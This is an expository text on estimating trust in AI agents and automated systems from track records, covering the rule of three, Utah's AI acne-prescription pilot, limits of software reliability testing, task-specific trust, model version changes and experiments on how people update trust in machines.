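If an agent completes n tasks without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Sixty tasks without a failure put the bound at about 5%, meaning that an agent with a higher failure rate would have had less than a one-in-twenty chance of producing that record. Lowering the bound to one in a thousand takes 3,000 tasks without a failure. A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n.

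The bound is deliberately pessimistic. Under a uniform prior, the truster's best estimate of the failure rate after n clean episodes is 1/(n + 2), about a third of the bound. The truster can still be fooled, especially when choosing among many agents. If a company gives sixty tasks to each of twenty agents that fail 5% of the time, it should expect about one to finish with a clean record, so that record would be very weak evidence of the agent's reliability.

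A clean record also predicts the distant future less reliably than it appears to. By the formula for long runs in the previous section, an agent that has completed n episodes without a failure has only about an even chance of completing the next n without one.

### Acne prescriptions in Utah

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot that puts these numbers into practice. An AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments to adults who have not visited a doctor. It scores facial photographs, then uses the score and the patient's medical history to choose from a short list of creams and gels. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes out, reviews the system's decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.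 Accounts of the details vary. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026), for example, describes the last stage as a monthly check of at least 10% of prescriptions.

If the physicians find no serious error among the first 100 patients, the 95% upper bound on the rate of such errors is about 3%. After 500 clean cases it is about 0.6%, or one patient in 170. A fault that seriously harmed one patient in ten would almost certainly have shown up among the first 100. A fault that harmed one in 2,000 would probably not have shown up, since there is a 78% chance that 500 patients would include no such case. If the system then treated 100,000 people, that fault would harm about fifty of them.

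These figures depend on what counts as an error. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) reports that, according to the company, clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate is 96% and every disagreement counts as a failure, the chance of no failures in the first hundred cases is under 2%. But physicians also disagree with each other about acne, so it makes more sense to count only something worse as a failure, such as prescribing a drug to someone who should never have it.

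The state's conditions treat the two kinds of error separately. According to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026), Nolla can move to the next stage only if its system agrees with the reviewing physicians in at least 95% of cases and misses no "hard stops", meaning patients it must pass to a physician because they do not qualify for the drug. With only 100 cases, a system that really agrees with physicians 93% of the time still has a 29% chance of passing the agreement test.

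The strength of the condition about hard stops depends on how many such patients turn up, although it sounds much stricter. If only five of the first 100 patients are hard stops and the system catches them all, the exact formula puts the upper bound on its miss rate at 45%. The other 95 patients provide evidence about how well the system treats ordinary acne, but almost none about whether it recognises the people it should not treat.

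Nolla also has evidence from before the launch. Its chief medical adviser, Zaid Fadul, says in KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* that the company tested more than 10,000 cases. If all of them were free of serious errors and resembled the patients in Utah, the bound would already be 0.03%, and another hundred cases would hardly change it. The live cases are useful mainly for testing whether that resemblance holds. A patient at home with a cheap phone and a half-remembered medical history may differ from the test cases. The patients' weekly check-ins could also show how their skin reacted weeks later, which neither the test set nor a physician's approval shows.

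A cautious truster could put the pessimistic end of the range into the inequality for stakes. With 100 clean cases, she can count on a success rate of about 97%, which justifies relying on the system if a failure is up to 32 times as bad as a success is good. With 500, the limit rises to about 165 times. HealthDay lists redness, dryness and peeling as the most likely side effects of these treatments, so 500 clean cases would probably be enough for most patients, but not for a drug that could kill someone. Utah's earlier pilot, run by the company Doctronic, renews prescriptions for 192 drugs for conditions that include diabetes and depression. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) reports that physicians review 250 patients' cases at the start. A clean record over those patients would leave an upper bound of 1.2% on the failure rate, and a mistake with these drugs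 can do much more damage than a mistake with an acne cream.

Utah does not claim to have settled how much evidence is enough. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) suspends certain rules for twelve months and expressly does not endorse the technology. John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, told reporters that AI systems practising medicine alone should have to meet the same high standards as people, and that he doubts they can.

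### Can testing show very high reliability?

Some systems need failure rates far lower than a few hundred cases could support. A commonly quoted requirement for critical equipment on civil aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. By the rule of three, a test that supported this figure would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. The requirement is not excessive, since it still allows roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over thirty years (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*).

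They argued that no available method could show that complex software meets a requirement of this kind before it goes into service. Engineers can estimate how often a metal part will break from the statistics of similar parts. Software fails when a particular combination of circumstances exposes a mistake in its design, rather than from wear, and a new program may have little in common with earlier ones.

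Finding and fixing a program's faults improves its reliability less and less as testing goes on. In one military-style command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the total testing time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure. After 130 failures, it was 70 times as long. Each further gain in reliability took proportionally more testing, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need a new period of running without failures before they can trust the repaired program as much as the old one.

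Other kinds of evidence, such as good engineering practice or backup systems, allow stronger claims. But Littlewood and Strigini concluded that even the combined evidence fell short of what some applications needed, often by several orders of magnitude. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA published a similar argument in the same year. The international safety standard IEC 61508 includes part of this argument. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard recommends statistical testing but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

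Engineers drew opposite lessons from this. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, report that some respected practitioners reject probabilities for design faults. These practitioners think the numbers are impossible to obtain and tempt people to delude themselves, and would rather insist on better working practices. Others used the argument to defend the existing rules for certifying aircraft software, saying that if nobody can demonstrate the required failure rate, regulators are right to certify without a demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini reply that these groups disagree about which practices make accidents rarer, and that nobody can settle this without estimating how often accidents will happen. This seems right, because refusing to state a probability does not remove the uncertainty, and a regulator who approves an aircraft has in effect judged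 the risk to be small enough.

Cheaper computing is a more promising answer because it lets engineers run enormous numbers of simulated tests. Littlewood and Strigini accept that this has moved the limits on what testing can show. But as the number of tests grows, the main doubt becomes whether the simulation resembles real use and whether the program that marks the results can recognise a failure. A billion simulated successes are weak evidence if there is a 1% chance that the marking program overlooks the failures that matter.

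In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) argue that engineers should treat such doubts formally. Suppose an expert is 99% sure that a system fails at most once in 10,000 uses. In the worst case, if she is wrong, the system fails every time. The probability of failure on the next use could then be as high as 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.0001, or slightly over 1%. Almost all of that comes from her doubt about the claim, so claiming a lower failure rate with the same confidence would barely reduce it.

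Littlewood and Strigini deny having set a fixed limit on what engineers can show, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 uses, though later writers often credited them with one. What engineers can show depends on the system, the evidence they can collect about it and their experience with similar systems. A shutdown program of a few lines may even be simple enough to support a claim that it contains no faults, which needs different evidence from a claim that it rarely fails.

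Wide use of software can also produce evidence faster than any test laboratory could. A million copies of a program running continuously accumulate three billion hours of operation in about four months. If the program stayed the same and people noticed every serious failure, this would be enough for the aircraft requirement. But the evidence would arrive only after a million users had taken the risk. When a system needs more reliability than anyone can show in advance, Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could set a less demanding requirement for its early life and openly defend it as a decision about acceptable risk.

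## Why trust holds only for certain tasks and circumstances

The rule of succession assumes that all the episodes are alike, but in real work they rarely are. The programmer's coding agent may fix a typo and then reorganise a customer database. Success with typos is poor evidence about databases, so she has to decide what she is trusting the agent to do before she can use its record.

### A truster, a trustee and a task

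*The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that you might trust a neighbour to water your plants while you are away but not to look after your daughter. Philosophers call this three-place trust, because it connects a truster, a trustee and a task. In two-place trust, one person trusts another, with no particular task in mind. Horsburgh drew the distinction in 1960, and most philosophers who have written about it since treat three-place trust as more basic. Katherine Hawley, for instance, defines trusting someone in general as relying on them to fulfil whatever commitments they have.

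Someone deciding whether to hand over a piece of work already has a task in mind, so she needs the three-place relation, in which one party trusts another to do something. Some philosophers think that simply trusting someone, with no task specified, is more basic. Paul Faulkner points out that an infant trusts its mother without any thought of a task. Jacopo Domenicucci and Richard Holton compare trust to love, and hardly anyone would explain Antony's love for Cleopatra by asking what he loves her for. These philosophers may be right about infants and lovers, but neither example involves deciding whether to delegate work.

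*Trust within Limits*, an article by the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, proposes a version in which the third place is a domain, such as database work, instead of a single act. This suits track records better because a domain can contain many episodes, while the programmer will ask for a particular database change only once.

The programmer's trust also depends on the circumstances, which we can treat as a fourth place in the trust relation. An agent may handle a task well when the documentation is up to date and badly when it isn't. Other circumstances change only the stakes. A recent backup makes a failure less harmful without making the agent more likely to succeed, so it should lower her estimate of her losses but not change her trust level.

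Teacy and colleagues limit each TRAVOS record to similar obligations and assess other obligations separately because an agent may behave differently when it provides different types of service. The best guide to how it will meet an obligation is therefore how it met similar ones in the past. The formulas don't define "similar", so the truster or her programmer has to.

### Mixing two records

Suppose a coding agent got 95 of 100 routine edits right but only 5 of 20 database migrations. A migration changes how a database stores its information, for example by splitting one table into two and moving the existing entries across. The table shows the results of applying the TRAVOS formulas to the edits, to the migrations, and to the two combined.

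| Record | Successes | Failures | Trust level | Confidence γ (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 95 | 5 | 0.94 | above 0.99 |
| Migrations | 5 | 15 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Both together | 100 | 20 | 0.83 | above 0.99 |

The combined trust level is far too high for migrations and too low for edits, but the confidence measure doesn't reflect either error. The formula treats all 120 episodes as draws from a single success rate, which 120 episodes are plenty to estimate. The combined level of 0.83 is a reasonable forecast only for a task picked at random from the same mix. If half of next month's tasks are migrations, the agent will probably succeed at about 61% of all tasks that month.

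Relying on the combined figure can lead the programmer into opposite mistakes, depending on how much time a failure wastes. With her usual break-even point of 0.909, she would do everything herself and miss a saving of about 11 minutes on each edit. If a failure wastes one hour instead of five, the break-even point is only 0.67, so she would hand over everything and lose about 35 minutes on the average migration.

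In Lee and See's terms, her trust has low functional specificity if she expects 0.83 from the agent on every task. If she instead expects 0.85 on edits and 0.80 on migrations, her trust is specific to each function but has poor resolution, because it differs by only 5 percentage points where the agent's results differ by 70. If the agent makes most of its mistakes late in long sessions, someone whose trust has high temporal specificity will expect less of it after three hours than after ten minutes.

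The effect of a failure on trust can be harder to confine to one task than the effect of a success. D'Cruz, in the handbook chapter *Trust and Distrust*, imagines distrusting someone to do the wiring in a house but not the plumbing. This distrust tends to spread. Someone who offered to do the wiring and wasn't up to it may not know the limits of their competence, which is a reason to doubt their offer to do the plumbing too. The same reasoning applies to a coding agent that starts every migration without voicing any doubt and breaks three out of four. The programmer learns that the agent is unreliable at migrations, and also that its willingness to start a task is weak evidence that it can finish. An agent that stopped and asked for help would have given her less reason to worry about its other work.

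### The reference class problem

After separating migrations from edits, the programmer could separate large migrations from small ones, and then small ones with good documentation from small ones without. Each division makes the record more relevant to the next task, but also shorter. If she counts only earlier episodes that match the next one in every respect, she will have none left.

This is the reference class problem, which philosophers have discussed since the nineteenth century. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, illustrate it with an insurer that wants to know how likely a customer, Alice, is to die within a year. The insurer must look at the death rate among people like Alice. Nobody is like her in every way, so it must choose which differences to ignore, and the answer may depend on which ones it ignores.

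Classes can overlap, so a narrower class isn't always available to decide between them. Suppose the next task is a small migration in the payment system. The agent has succeeded at 4 of 5 small migrations, for a trust level of 0.71, and at 2 of 10 tasks in the payment system, for a trust level of 0.25. It has never done a small migration in the payment system. The programmer can't determine from the counts alone which trust level to use.

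She may learn more by looking at the failures. If all eight failures in the payment system were large migrations, size may have caused them, and 0.71 looks like the better guess. But she has not yet seen an episode that tests this explanation.

Roth and Tolbert argue that the problem is less serious for someone who makes many predictions. Suppose a large company has one forecasting rule based on the size of a task and another based on the system it affects. For small payment migrations, one rule forecasts a success rate of 0.25 and the other 0.71, so the company can track those tasks as a separate reference class. If the agent succeeds at 120 of the next 200, the first forecast was badly wrong and the second somewhat too high, and the company can correct both rules. As long as two rules often disagree by a wide margin, there will be enough cases to show that at least one needs correcting.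 This is little help to a programmer with a single small payment migration to do today, or with tasks that come up twice a year, which may include some of the most dangerous ones.

### Partial pooling

Statisticians often use partial pooling, a compromise between one combined record and many separate ones. The truster keeps a separate record for each type of task but pulls the estimate for each type towards the average for all types. The pull is stronger when the type has fewer episodes.

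For a type with m successes and n failures, the trust level becomes

(m + wμ)/(m + n + w)

where μ is the average success rate across types and w is the weight of that average, measured in imaginary episodes. This is the same calculation as starting from a prior with α = wμ and β = w(1 − μ). The weight depends on how much the types differ. If their success rates follow a beta distribution with a standard deviation of σ, then

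w = μ(1 − μ)/σ² − 1

Suppose the average success rate across task types is 0.8. The next table shows the resulting trust levels for edits, migrations, and a new type of task at which the agent has succeeded once.

| Type of task | Record | Types differ a lot (σ = 0.2, w = 3) | Types differ moderately (σ = 0.1, w = 15) | Types differ little (σ = 0.05, w = 63) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine edits | 95 of 100 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
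| Migrations | 5 of 20 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.67 |
| New type | 1 of 1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

The programmer can use the records to estimate σ. Here they practically rule out the last column. If σ were 0.05, a success rate below 0.7 would be very unusual, and an agent with a rate of 0.7 would have less than a one in 20,000 chance of getting five or fewer migrations right out of twenty. So the types must differ more than that, and the weight should be small. With only two or three types, though, any estimate of σ is rough.

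Partial pooling still requires someone to choose the types. If the programmer sorted the tasks by day of the week, the formula would give a trust level for each day from Monday to Friday. Those levels would be close together, which would suggest that the day doesn't matter, but she would have to think of sorting by size herself. She also has to decide which tasks to include in the average. If she added several kinds of trivial task at which the agent never fails, μ would rise, and so would the trust level for migrations, even though she had learned nothing new about migrations.

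This objection is serious when the unfamiliar tasks are also the risky ones. Most of the record comes from easy tasks because they are common, so an agent that has never worked on the payment system starts there with a good reputation earned mostly on easier work. For such tasks, the programmer would do better to average only over other difficult work, or to start from the sceptical prior and check everything. Partial pooling is still better than a single combined record, because evidence from migrations can eventually outweigh the average as more of it accumulates.

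### Uneven success in current AI systems

Differences of this size occur in practice. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often coding agents completed tasks for the company's researchers without help. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs, in which a model learns from data, but 35% of the time at launching those runs and 25% at writing code for the systems that serve finished models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same data, adds rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments in which models are trained and tested.

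OpenAI also sorts the tasks by length. In October the agents completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. A researcher with three hours' worth of serving code to write therefore has a reference class problem, because the completion rate is 46% for tasks of that length but 25% for serving code. Broader categories hide some of the variation between tasks. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives rates from August to October of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, a range of 26 points, compared with 54 points across individual tasks.

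We often use difficulty to judge which tasks are similar for a human colleague. For example, we expect an engineer who can design a database to be able to rename a column. Difficulty is a less reliable guide for AI models, which *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) describes as "jagged" because they can match experts at many hard tasks but fail at others that most people find simple. A truster who groups tasks by how hard she would find them may therefore put together tasks on which a model has very different success rates. The paper proposes measuring each model's profile of strengths and weaknesses, which would give trusters a better basis for grouping tasks.

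OpenAI's figures also depend on which tasks its researchers delegate. The rate for tasks of two to four hours doubled from 23% in March to 46% in October, but Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports the company's warning that some of the gain may come from changes in what researchers delegate. For example, if an agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of serving tasks, its overall rate is 52% when researchers assign equal numbers of each, but 68% when four tasks in five are monitoring, even though the agent has not improved.

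The same thing can happen within a class of tasks. If researchers delegate only the serving tasks that look manageable, the 25% success rate is too optimistic for the rest. A published success rate is evidence about tasks that someone thought worth delegating, so it doesn't cover the additional tasks a truster hands over when they start to delegate more freely.

### Does a new version inherit the old record?

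Developers replace their models every few months, often under the same product name. Whether the new version is "the same trustee" matters less to the programmer than how well the old version's results predict the new one's, which can differ from task to task.

In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much models change between versions. They tested three successive generations of each of four open model families, using 200 questions from each of five tests of truthfulness, social bias and safety. From one generation to the next, a family's score on a test moved by 8 percentage points on average, and 47.5% of the changes were for the worse. In a simulation with no real change between generations, chance alone produced an average difference of about 2.2 points. On the truthfulness test, the Qwen family's score rose from 42.5% to 51.3% and then fell to 24.7%.

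Fan and colleagues conclude that people should test each new release instead of relying on the previous release's score. Their models were small, and they used modified versions of four of the five tests, so the figure of 8 points may not apply to a leading coding agent. But the study is good evidence that releases in the same model family can behave differently.

Some patterns of trust may persist even when the overall level of trust changes. *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) repeated experiments from mid-2024 on whether language models trust algorithms or human experts more. Newer models from the same families behaved noticeably differently, and rated the algorithm above the human more often than their predecessors had. But the more complex model was still more likely to favour the algorithm and, when it had to pick between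 the algorithm and the human, to choose the stronger predictor.

The old record can serve as the prior for the new version. How much should it count? The formula for w gives an answer if σ now stands for the typical change between versions and we add the truster's remaining uncertainty about the old version:

w = μ(1 − μ)/(s² + σ²) − 1

Here μ is the old trust level and s is the standard deviation of the old beta curve. The formula assumes that the new version is as likely to be worse as better.

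For the programmer with 57 successes and 3 failures, μ is 0.935 and s is about 0.03. If she thinks that success rates typically change by 5 points between versions, w is about 16, so her sixty episodes should count as roughly sixteen. If they typically change by 10 points, which is close to what Fan and colleagues found, her record should count as four or five episodes. That may be too harsh, since an agent with a success rate near the top of the scale has less room to improve. A longer record would hardly help, because with typical changes of 5 points, even perfect knowledge of the old version's success rate would count as only about 23 episodes.

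The discount doesn't change her trust level at first, but it makes her respond faster to new evidence. Suppose the new version fails at its first task. If she had carried over the full record, her trust level would fall from 0.935 to 0.921, still above her break-even point of 0.909. With the record discounted to sixteen episodes, it falls to 0.88, so she should go back to writing the code herself. If she had discarded the old record and started from a uniform prior, it would fall to 0.33, which seems an overreaction to one failure by the successor of a good agent.

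Old failures need discounting too. Suppose the agent with 5 successes in 20 migrations gets an update, and the new version completes its first five migrations correctly. If all the old episodes count fully, its trust level is 0.41. But if the update could easily have changed the success rate at migrations by 20 percentage points, the twenty old episodes should count as about three, and the trust level is 0.72. A truster who never discounts old failures will miss improvements like this one, especially if her distrust stops her from trying the new version. The safest way to test it is to give it a few migrations on a copy of the database.

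People don't always adjust their trust after a system is updated. *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) cites research by Zhang and colleagues in which users often kept their trust in a system after an update made it worse. It also cites a finding by Pareek and colleagues that simply telling users about an update can help repair their trust after a failure. This may be because the notice lets users attribute the failure to the old version, which is justified only if the update fixed the fault.

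A truster can discount an old record only if she knows something has changed. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), a study of users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o model, points out that a model's behaviour can change substantially while its name stays the same. It also argues that a technical successor may not replace the old model for people whose ways of working depended on the old model's characteristics. Fan and colleagues recommend that developers publish the exact version and test date with every score. If the coding agent also recorded its version with each piece of work, the programmer could tell which of her sixty episodes came from the current version.

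## How people update their trust in machines

Someone who follows the rule of succession changes their trust by a definite amount after each success or failure, so researchers can test how closely people follow the rule. They have a participant watch a machine make decisions one at a time, ask after each outcome how much the participant trusts it, and check whether the answers change in the direction and by the amount the rule predicts.

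### The pasteurisation plant

Some of the best-known early experiments used a computer simulation of a pasteurisation plant, which heats a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. Lee ran four of them under the psychologist Neville Moray and described them in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992). Operators could use the plant's three automatic controllers or do the work by hand. Some faults in the plant were brief and others continued. Operators rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in their own manual control.

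A fault affected operators' trust over several trials, so a brief fault still affected it after the plant was working normally again. Lee needed operators' self-confidence as well as their trust to explain when they switched between automatic and manual control. A statistical model that combined the two with each operator's general leaning for or against automation accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in their use of the controllers. Self-confidence matters because operators compare the controller's ability with their own. An operator who expects a controller to succeed 80% of the time should use it if she would succeed only 60% of the time herself, but not if she would succeed 95% of the time.

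*Trust in automation. Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) reports two experiments with a simulated plant. Operators' trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed to them. Any sign of incompetence lowered it, even a flaw that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. A TRAVOS agent that judged only the final result would have recorded a success in such a case. The operators may have had the better method, because a controller that behaves oddly without doing harm may cause harm later. With a few exceptions, though, trust changed very little with experience.

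The basis of this trust is less clear. Muir and Moray found that it rested first on faith, roughly a belief that the machine would cope with whatever came up, then on the machine's dependability, and finally on its predictability. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates and found that dependability was the best predictor of trust throughout. The students also used automatic control more than manual control, unlike the original operators. The two groups, studied 25 years apart, may have started with different expectations of machines, which is a reason not to treat either pattern as general.

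### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, turned findings of this kind into a formula by giving each person her own weights in the beta model. A success adds w_s to α and a failure adds w_f to β, instead of adding 1. A person's predicted trust is still the mean of the beta distribution, α/(α + β).

The model therefore describes a person with four numbers: her starting values α₀ and β₀, and her weights w_s and w_f. If w_f is 2.5 times w_s, one failure counts as much as 2.5 failures would if she weighted both outcomes equally.

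Guo and Yang tested the model on data from an earlier experiment, in which people carried out a simulated surveillance mission with four drones. Participants steered the drones with a joystick and searched their images for threats, but could see only one of the two displays at a time. The drones also had a threat detector that was 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. The mission lasted 100 trials, or about an hour, and participants reported their trust after every trial. Guo and Yang used data from the 39 participants whose detector gave a simple yes or no.

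To predict one person's trust, Guo and Yang estimated typical values of the four numbers from the other 38 people. They then adjusted these values to fit the person's own reports from the first ten trials and from every tenth trial after that. Their model's typical error (the square root of the average squared error) was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1. The error was 0.101 for a version of Lee and Moray's model, which calculates trust from its previous value, the machine's performance and any failures, and 0.139 for a third model, Optimo. The comparison somewhat favours the new model, because Guo and Yang had to remove information about the person's behaviour from the other two. The new model's accuracy also depends on regular reports, and its error rose to 0.085 when people reported only every 25 trials.

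The model fit some participants better than others. Guo and Yang sorted the participants into three types by prediction error and average trust. "Bayesian decision makers" changed their trust in response to the drones' performance, and their trust settled as the trials went on. The trust of "oscillators" swung up and down far more than the drones' performance could explain. The four "disbelievers" reported very low trust almost throughout, whatever the drones did.

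### Where trust settles

For most participants, w_f was larger than w_s. To see what this does in the long run, suppose a machine has a fixed success rate r. After n episodes it has succeeded about rn times and failed about (1 − r)n times, so trust is about

(α₀ + rn·w_s) ÷ (α₀ + β₀ + rn·w_s + (1 − r)n·w_f)

We can divide the top and bottom by n. As n grows, α₀/n and β₀/n shrink to nothing, which leaves

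r·w_s/(r·w_s + (1 − r)·w_f)

If the weights are equal, they cancel and trust settles at r, the machine's success rate, as it should. But with the weights Guo and Yang use in an illustration, 20 for a success and 50 for a failure, trust in a machine that succeeds 90% of the time settles at 18/(18 + 5), or about 0.78.

| Real success rate | Long-run trust if failures count 2.5 times as much |
|---|---|
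| 0.50 | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.48 |
| 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 0.95 | 0.88 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 |

More evidence reduces the effect of a mistaken prior, but it does not correct a mistaken weight, which applies to every new episode. It can even make the truster surer of the wrong answer. After 100 episodes with these weights, her curve is centred around 0.78, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point. If she calculated TRAVOS's confidence from her weighted counts, she would be almost certain, wrongly, that the real success rate lies within ten points of 0.78.

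In the long run, a person's estimate of the agent's odds of success equals the real odds multiplied by w_s/w_f. The programmer whose break-even point is 0.909 needs odds of 10 to 1 before she hands over a task. If she counts each failure as 2.5 failures, the real odds have to be 25 to 1, a success rate of about 96%. She would never settle on using an agent that succeeds 95% of the time, although it would save her more than 13 minutes per task.

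This may not be a bias, for two reasons. First, participants in the drone experiment rated their trust and the drones' reliability separately, so someone who reports a trust of 0.78 may know that the detector is right nine times in ten and still feel uneasy about the tenth. Second, a truster with unequal weights makes the same choices as one who estimates success rates correctly but thinks a failure does 2.5 times as much harm. If failures do more harm than the official tally shows, because they damage the truster's reputation or take days to find, her choices may be sensible even though her estimate is too low.

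### Do failures really count for more?

A failure often lowers trust by more than a success raises it, but people may still be giving the two equal weight. The standard update, which weights them equally, has the same effect whenever trust is above one half, because a failure is then less expected than a success. If successes have a weight of 20 and failures a weight of 50, and the record is long, a failure moves trust further at any level above about 0.29. To detect extra weight on failures, researchers have to compare how much people's trust changes with how much it would change under the standard update.

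Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, ran an experiment with 240 people in the United States. Each worked through ten grammar questions, ten travel plans and ten questions about pictures, in random order. The researchers scripted an AI assistant's answers to be right on 30% of the grammar questions, 60% of the travel plans and 90% of the picture questions. Each time, participants chose whether to use the AI, saw the correct answer, and then estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time.

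The researchers also measured how firmly each person held her starting estimate by asking, before each task, what she would believe if the AI's next answer were right and what she would believe if it were wrong. Suppose she starts at 60% and says she would move to 64% or 54%. A beta prior with a weight of nine imaginary episodes gives these answers, since (5.4 + 1)/10 is 0.64 and 5.4/10 is 0.54. The formula then determines how far she should move after each later outcome.

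Participants revised their estimates in the right direction, but on average by only about half as much as the formula prescribed. The benchmark came from their own answers, so they changed their minds less than those answers implied they would. Still, an estimate of the AI ten points higher raised the odds of using it by about 21%, while ten points more confidence in their own ability lowered the odds by about 14%. This agrees with Lee's finding from the pasteurisation plant that people weigh their trust in a machine against their confidence in themselves.

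In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the same 7,200 trials behind this average and found that people did not change their reported estimate after 67.3% of them. When people did change it, they moved it about 95% as far as the formula prescribed. This doesn't prove that people learn at nearly the right rate, because the 95% figure excludes every trial on which they reported no change.

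Some of the unchanged reports probably reflect rounding. A person who starts at 90% with a weight of nine should move to 91% after a success, and may not bother to move the slider one point. But small changes add up over ten trials, and some people never moved the slider in any of the thirty. They saw outcomes just as surprising as the others did, yet their final estimates were off by about 30 percentage points on average, compared with 21 for everyone else. They may have ignored the evidence or learned from it without reporting the change, and the data don't show which.

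The same reanalysis gives some support to the idea that failures count for more. A failure was more likely to change the reported estimate than an equally surprising success. Of the patterns that involved any change, the most common was responding differently to good and bad news. But part of the difference could arise because someone who already reports 95% has little room to go up. The method was also unreliable at telling patterns apart, and in simulated tests it correctly identified this one only 40% of the time.

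In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) found a case where people learned more from a machine's successes than from its failures. They asked 200 people to judge, over 50 trials, whether an AI had correctly identified which colour of dot was more common. The only useful clue was the AI's stated confidence. The AI was overconfident for some participants and underconfident for others, and both groups learned to correct for this. With the overconfident AI, participants judged 55% of the first ten answers correctly and 87% of the last ten. They learned more from errors when the AI was overconfident and more from successes when it was underconfident. This suggests that people give more weight to whichever outcome is more informative about the machine, and that failures are more informative when the machine is overconfident.

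In another group, high confidence meant that the AI was probably wrong, and 44% of these people had not learned the pattern by the end. In the other groups, fewer than 15% failed to learn.

*Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) models people for whom a failure affects trust 1.5 times as much as a success. With a robot that succeeds 90% of the time, these simulated people lose only 0.13 units of trust for each unit they gain, because failures are rare. The arithmetic is sound, but the result is weak evidence about real people because the simulated ones gained more trust than they lost even with a robot that failed 70% of the time.

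### Five confident mistakes

In the drone mission, failures were scattered among successes. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) placed several failures together in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* to see how trust recovers. Participants played a 60-round betting game with a simulated question-answering system. In each round, they saw a question, the system's answer and its stated confidence, decided whether the answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on that decision, and then learned the result. The questions had made-up premises so that nobody could look up the answers.

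In ordinary rounds the system was right 70% of the time, and its stated confidence was generally higher when it was right. A control group played 60 of these rounds. Another group played ten, then five in which the system was wrong but its stated confidence was 70% to 100%, and then 45 more ordinary rounds. The control group bet 7 cents on average, while the group that saw the confident mistakes bet 5 cents. The second group also judged fewer answers correctly (78% against 89%) and earned less per round after the mistakes (4.0 cents against 5.2). Five correct answers with low stated confidence reduced bets less.

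To estimate how much trust should have returned, suppose a participant counts each ordinary round as a success for the system's confidence rating and each confident mistake as a failure. If she starts with a uniform prior, her trust in the rating is 0.92 after ten rounds, 0.65 after the five mistakes and 0.90 at the end, so she regains nearly all the trust she lost. If she gives each failure 2.5 times the weight of a success, her trust ends at 0.81.

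The participants' bets recovered less than either calculation suggests. In a version of the experiment that varied the number of mistakes, the group with five mistakes bet an average of 5.4 cents soon after them and 5.3 cents after round 40. Their judgement of the system improved from 86% to 90% correct, close to the control group's 92%, but they were still reluctant to bet on it.

Participants bet on their own verdict on an answer, and could bet 10 cents that it was wrong. A low bet therefore shows doubt about their ability to judge the system, which is not quite the same as expecting it to fail. They had some reason for this doubt. If a system is right 70% of the time and its answers are independent, the chance that it gets five particular answers in a row wrong is only about one in 400. A participant who noticed the run of wrong answers had good reason to suspect that the system's behaviour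 could change, and might change again.

A single confident mistake lowered bets by about half a cent, which could have been chance. Three mistakes lowered them by 0.8 cents and five by 1.4. Seven or nine did not lower bets any further, but earnings kept falling, from 5.3 cents per round with no mistakes to 2.9 with nine.

### How distrust spreads between tasks

Dhuliawala and colleagues also mixed trivia with mathematics and made the system confidently wrong about only one of the two. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on the affected type and by 0.53 cents on the other. Participants distinguished between the types, but more than half of the drop carried over to the unaffected type.

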